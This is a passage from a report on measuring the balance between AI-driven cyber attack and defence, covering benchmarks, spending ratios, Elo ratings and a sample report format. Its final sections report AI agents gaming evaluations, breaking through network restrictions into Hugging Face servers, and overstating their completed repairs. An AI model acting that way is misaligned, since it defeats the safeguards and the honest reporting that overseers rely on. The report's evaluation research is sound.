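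The tasks also start from different points, and defence's lead in BountyBench disappears when both sides start with only the code. Given descriptions of the flaws, the o3 agent fixed 90% and exploited 47.5%. With only the code, an agent has to find a flaw first. The finding task already requires a working exploit, so an attacker succeeds 12.5% of the time. A defender has to find the flaw and then fix it, which works about 11% of the time (0.125 × 0.9) if the two steps are independent.

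Fogelson and colleagues argue that, in general, attack and defence need not share a performance scale, and that what matters is how the two interact. A direct contest produces a single result for both sides, such as the share of attempts that succeed. Separate scores are more useful for tracking how each side's performance changes on a fixed test, as in the comparison of the two GPT models.

### What each side has to spend

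Even when attack and defence are tested against each other, the result at one budget may be a poor predictor of the result at another. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the computing power needed to get past a language model's safeguards, and finds large differences that success rates at a fixed number of tries do not show.

A *spending ratio* is the factor by which defenders must raise their spending to cancel a tenfold rise in attackers' spending. To estimate it, testers build the same defence at several budgets and find out how much attackers must spend to beat each version at some fixed rate, such as 2% of attempts. If the attackers' cost grows in proportion to D^s, where D is the defender's spending, then the spending ratio is

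10^(1/s)

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, s is the slope of the line.

| Slope s | What defenders must do when attackers spend ten times as much |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Spend 100 times as much |
| 0.8 | Spend 18 times as much |
| 1 | Spend 10 times as much |
| 2 | Spend 3.2 times as much |

Suppose a company spends $1 million on a defence with a slope of 0.5. If cheaper AI lets attackers do ten times as much for the same money, the company would have to spend $100 million to regain the same level of protection, so it would do better to look for a different kind of defence.

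*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured such slopes for language models that classify text, for instance as spam or not spam. The defence was adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it to answer correctly anyway. The slope was below 1 at every model size tested, so when attackers and defenders both doubled their computing power, attackers succeeded more often. But attacks on larger models needed more computing power to begin with, and the attackers' advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues think that defence could eventually require less computing power than attack if this trend continues, though this extrapolates well beyond the models they tested.

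In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed public data on the same kind of training to estimate how much defence a larger model needs. The computing power required to bring attackers' success rate below 10% grew in proportion to model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much defensive training. The computing power needed for the original training grows faster than this, so defence would take a smaller share of the total for larger models. This is consistent with Howe and colleagues' finding that defenders fall behind when both sides use more computing power on a model of a given size.

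These experiments used fairly small models doing simple tasks, so the exact slopes probably don't apply to current AI agents. The finding that attackers succeed more often when they use more computing power seems to apply to them too. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports it for an automated attacker that can test its attacks on the defending model before submitting one.

A spending ratio applies to one method of defence. In Lohn's model of layered defences, a defender with three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time can cancel a tenfold increase in attempts by adding a fourth such layer. If each layer costs the same, the defender spends a third more.

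### Ratings from repeated matches

When many attackers and defenders meet repeatedly, testers can summarise the results with Elo ratings, which chess players use. The chance that player A beats player B depends on the difference between their ratings:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

After each match, the winner gains points and the loser loses the same number. *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the change is 16 times the difference between the actual result (1 for a win) and the expected one. If a detector and an attacker both start at 1,500, each has an expected result of 0.5, so a win for the detector moves it to 1,508 and the attacker to 1,492.

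Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 300 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change any predicted result. Fogelson and colleagues explain that a rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, and that a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the two players' combined strength. This is the ratio form from contest theory with m equal to 1. If better AI doubles everyone's strength, the chances of winning don't change, so the ratings stay the same. Ratings therefore rank the players in a pool but can't be used to tell whether the whole pool has improved.

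Testers can solve this by keeping an unchanging player in the pool. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) does so by subtracting the rating of a player that moves at random. For security, the natural choice is last year's detector. Suppose testers fix its rating at 1,500 and it beats this year's attackers only 24% of the time. By the formula, the attackers are 200 points stronger, at 1,700. If this year's detector beats the same attackers half the time, it is also at 1,700. Both sides have gained 200 points, but testers could not see this if the old detector had left the pool.

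A single rating also hides weaknesses that attackers can choose to exploit. Jain and colleagues ran 60 battles for each defending model on each of several tasks, always with the same attacking model. These are the numbers of battles the attacker won on two of them:

| Defending model | Task that involves keeping a password secret | Task with forged instructions from an authority | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
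| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 38 of 120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 of 60 | 47 of 60 | 59 of 120 |

Claude would get the better rating overall. A company that mainly worries about leaked passwords should prefer Gemini.

### A report format

A developer can show the gap by publishing a few more results beside the detector's score. The table gives such results for an invented detector that scans email attachments for malicious software. The testers keep last year's version and have this year's attackers attack both it and the current one. In each attempt, an attacker has $50 and up to 15 tries to get one malicious file through. Attackers learn whether each file got through but can't see the detector's code.

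| What to report | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Level: share caught of 10,000 malicious files from 2024 | 95% | 97% |
| Attempts stopped in the 2025 test, by 2025 attackers | 344 of 400 (86%) | not yet built |
| Attempts stopped in the 2026 test, by 2026 attackers | 260 of 400 (65%) | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| 95% interval for the 2026 test | 60% to 70% | 81% to 88% |
| Weakest of five kinds of attack in the 2026 test | 36 of 80 (45%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
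| Attempts stopped when 2026 attackers have $500 each | 19 of 40 (48%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| Developer's yearly spending on the detector | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| Harmless files wrongly blocked | 20 of 100,000 | 30 of 100,000 |
| Email downtime caused by the detector in a year | 1 hour | 3 hours |

The level rose by 2 percentage points. The gap barely moved. The defence stopped 86% of attempts in 2025 and 85% in 2026, and with 400 attempts a year the test can't detect changes smaller than about 5 points. The developer is spending a third more to get the same result, which is an example of the Red Queen effect.

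Customers who haven't updated from the 2025 version let through 35% of the 2026 attackers' attempts, instead of 15%. The same version stopped 86% of attempts a year earlier, and the fall to 65% is a measure of how much the attackers improved. This comparison is like two rows of a generation table, except that the attackers can adapt to each version.

Testers can't save money by taking the attacks that beat a detector's new version and replaying them on the old one. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, 67% worked again on the same model but only 12% worked on a different one. A detector's old and new versions are more similar than two companies' models are to each other, but replaying would still make the old version look safer than it is.

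With ten times the budget, attackers' success rate against the 2026 version rises from 15% to 28%. There were only 40 attempts at that budget, so the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 43%. The increase in wrongly blocked files, from 20 to 30, could also be due to chance. The extra downtime matters more, because customers may not want a detector that stops more attacks but takes their email offline for longer.

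The intervals assume that attempts are independent, which is rarely quite true because several attempts may rely on the same trick or target the same software. When Heldt and colleagues allowed for flaws that came from the same codebase, the interval for Claude Opus 4.7's repair deficit widened from 14–31 percentage points to 7–38. The intervals also don't account for attackers who are cleverer than the testers.

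The table does not include harm, which a customer would have to estimate by multiplying the failure rate by the number of malicious files that reach its own mail system.

### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Testing against live attackers costs more than replaying an archive. In the invented example, each version faces 400 attempts at $50 and 40 at $500, so testing both versions costs at most $80,000, or 4% of the developer's yearly spending on the detector. AI agents can make these tests quite cheap. The model fees for Balassone and colleagues' matches came to $194, a little over $4 per team per match. Setting up realistic systems takes far more work. Zhang and colleagues spent up to tens of hours on each addition to BountyBench. Developers could share this work by using the same set-ups, which they can reuse for several years if they add new flaws.

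Secrecy is harder to deal with. A developer that publishes the methods that beat its detector is helping criminals, who could use even the success rate at $500 to choose which product to attack first. Heldt and colleagues published anonymous results and the scripts that calculate their tables, but withheld the exploits, the patches and the names of the flawed programs. Readers can check the arithmetic but must apply for access to repeat the tests. A developer could publish the level and the main result, and give the figures for larger budgets only to customers, insurers and regulators. It could also publish fingerprints of the test files in advance, as Anthropic does with its unpublished flaws, to prove later that it didn't swap them.

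A developer can also make its product look good by choosing weak attackers or a small budget. This may happen by accident if the attackers are AI models that refuse to attack. In BountyBench, Codex CLI with o3 refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time. A single attacking model may also miss attacks that others find. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together discovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone, though in three times as many battles.

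AI agents can cheat in tests too. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. The most extreme case that Heldt and colleagues describe happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a benchmark broke through network restrictions and got into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents' reports of success are also unreliable. In Heldt and colleagues' audit, agents had described 12 repairs to non-public software as complete, but 9 of them got less than full marks.

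An outside body could prevent much of this by choosing the attackers and the budgets, paying human attackers for each success, and replacing some of the tasks every year so that models can't have memorised them. As with stored attacks, it should also check that the attackers can beat a system with no detector.
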